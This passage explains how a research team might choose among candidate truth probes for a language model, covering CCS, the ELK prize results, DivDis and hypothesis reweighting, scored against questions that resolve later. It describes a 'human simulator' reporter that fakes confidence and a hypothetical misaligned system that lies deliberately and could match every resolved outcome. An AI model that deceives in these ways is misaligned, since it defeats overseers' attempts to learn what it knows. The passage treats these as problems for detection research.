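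These methods suit the large collections of familiar facts that a team uses to choose a layer or a penalty. They are much less useful for 40 resolved questions, where a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points before the algorithm adds any noise. The guarantees for Thresholdout also assume that the data are independent samples from one source, which events in successive months may not be. The team can't detect aliasing with a reusable holdout, or with any other held-out data from the same source. For the final choice, the team should use each batch of outcomes once, then add it to the fitting data and wait for another.

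### Can the team choose without waiting?

Burns hoped to choose among the last few candidate features without any labels, at least for models that know more than people do. On a question that no person can answer, a feature that represents what a human would say should give a probability near 50%, while one that represents what the model takes to be true should give a confident answer. If only those two candidates remained, researchers would keep the more confident one.

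Existing methods don't produce the pattern of confidence that this test requires. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to school maths problems with political value judgments, which have no agreed right answer. A good method would give confident scores on the maths and uncertain scores on the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths, where 50% means equal confidence on both. Every method that used no labels, or only labels for an easier task, scored below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. The CCS loss includes a term that rewards confidence, whatever the probe tracks.

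The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a theoretical counterexample to proposals that reward a reporter, like the one in the diamond example, when its answers are difficult to predict. The human simulator can still earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one possible world that fits what people can see, and answering as though that world were real. Its answers would be confident without drawing on anything the predictor knows.

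Choosing between forecasts by their confidence can favour the wrong candidate. In the drug example, B's 20% is more confident than A's 35%, even if 35% is the best estimate that the model's information allows. A proper scoring rule gives confident forecasts better scores only when the outcomes justify that confidence.

Burns proposed a different test for models that also represent what a misaligned AI system would say. If one candidate tracks truth and a second tracks the misaligned system's answers, they disagree exactly when that system lies. Burns suggested that a model simulating deliberate lies would have to represent when they occur. The disagreements should therefore be easier to predict from the activations behind the second candidate than from those behind the first. This remains a conjecture, and the test wouldn't help distinguish A from B, because informed people who are wrong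 about a drug aren't lying.

### Should labels fit the candidates or test them?

In response to Burns, Paul Christiano argued more generally that adding whatever labels exist to an unsupervised method should make it more likely to work, but that a method that needs those labels to do well has probably overfitted. He wasn't sure whether to train for consistency and validate with labels, or to train with labels and validate by checking consistency. Burns doubted that one would learn much from finding that a label-trained probe was consistent. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem supports that doubt, since any yes-or-no property can be perfectly consistent. Canavan and colleagues trained on both by adding the CCS loss to the errors on an easy labelled task, and found that this helped only partly.

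Familiar facts are plentiful and can't separate A from B, so the team gains little by holding back more of them than it needs to detect overfitting. Outcomes on which the candidates disagree are scarce, and are much more useful for testing than for training. As with the drug trial, a probe refitted to these outcomes would probably match them whatever it tracked, whereas choosing between two existing candidates uses only one bit of information from them.

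Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, built a method on this idea, known as DivDis. Their illustration is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can succeed by recognising the animal or the background, and the label of one cow in a desert would show which it has done. DivDis works in two stages:

- It trains several classifiers, called heads, to fit the labelled data while making their answers on new, unlabelled data as statistically independent as possible. Independence works better than opposition, because a head and its exact reverse use the same feature.
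- It finds the new examples on which the heads differ most, asks a person to label a few of them, and keeps the most accurate head.

On a set of bird photographs where background and species always matched in the labelled data, the chosen head was right 82.4% of the time on the hardest group of birds, compared with 34.8% for a pair of independently trained models. In experiments that varied the number of labels, DivDis with 4 labels from the new data did better than two methods that trained further on 128.

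For truth probes, the labelled data would be familiar facts and the new data would be open questions. The team could then deliberately fit probes that disagree on the open questions, instead of relying on chance to produce different candidates. The main practical difference is that the team would have to wait for the questions to resolve, whereas anyone can label a picture of a cow in a desert immediately.

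*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that DivDis and a similar method depend heavily on the unlabelled data. Accuracy could fall by 30 percentage points when the data moved away from the mixture that suited the method. Training more than two heads gave no meaningful improvement. In the main test, DivDis did best when the two features agreed on half the examples. Truth and informed opinion agree more often than that, on 30 of the 40 questions in the example above, so a search for independent probes may miss the pair the team wants.

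A later method keeps all the heads and changes their weights. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, adapt models of human preferences to a particular user with as few as one to five labelled examples. With the log score, their update is ordinary Bayesian updating, but a single mislabelled example can reduce a good head's weight almost to zero. They got better results by counting errors, which multiplies a head's weight by 1/e for each mistake. If A makes two mistakes and B makes eight, this favours A by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, the same as assuming an error rate of 27%. Unlike weights based on easy facts, weights based on disputed outcomes can separate aliased candidates. In a synthetic test, further training overtook reweighting once labels were plentiful. The same may be true of truth probes, so a team with thousands of resolved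 questions might do better to refit on most of them and keep the rest for testing.

### What the winner may be tracking

Selection identifies which of the team's candidates best predicted the recorded outcomes, but it can't supply a truth probe if none of them was one. Benoit and colleagues make this point about DivDis, whose second stage can only choose from what the first stage found. A team can detect some failures by including simple rivals in the comparison, such as a constant 50% and the experts' published forecasts. If A beats B but not the published forecasts, A may also be tracking opinion, only less accurately.

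Even if probe A beat all of these, its success could have other explanations. It might match the opinions of a small group of forecasters who are usually better than the specialists, in which case it would share the forecasters' mistakes on questions where they have no special skill. Testing it on more outcomes, from more varied subjects, could reveal this.

Waiting cannot help with questions that people will never be able to settle, because every later-resolving fact is one that somebody eventually learns. A probe for what people will eventually conclude would therefore match every recorded outcome, even if people never discovered some of their mistakes. The candidate that Burns worried about, which tracks what a misaligned system would say, could also be right whenever people were going to find out the answer. In that case, a perfect record on resolved questions would not be evidence that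 a probe tracks truth rather than what such a system would say.
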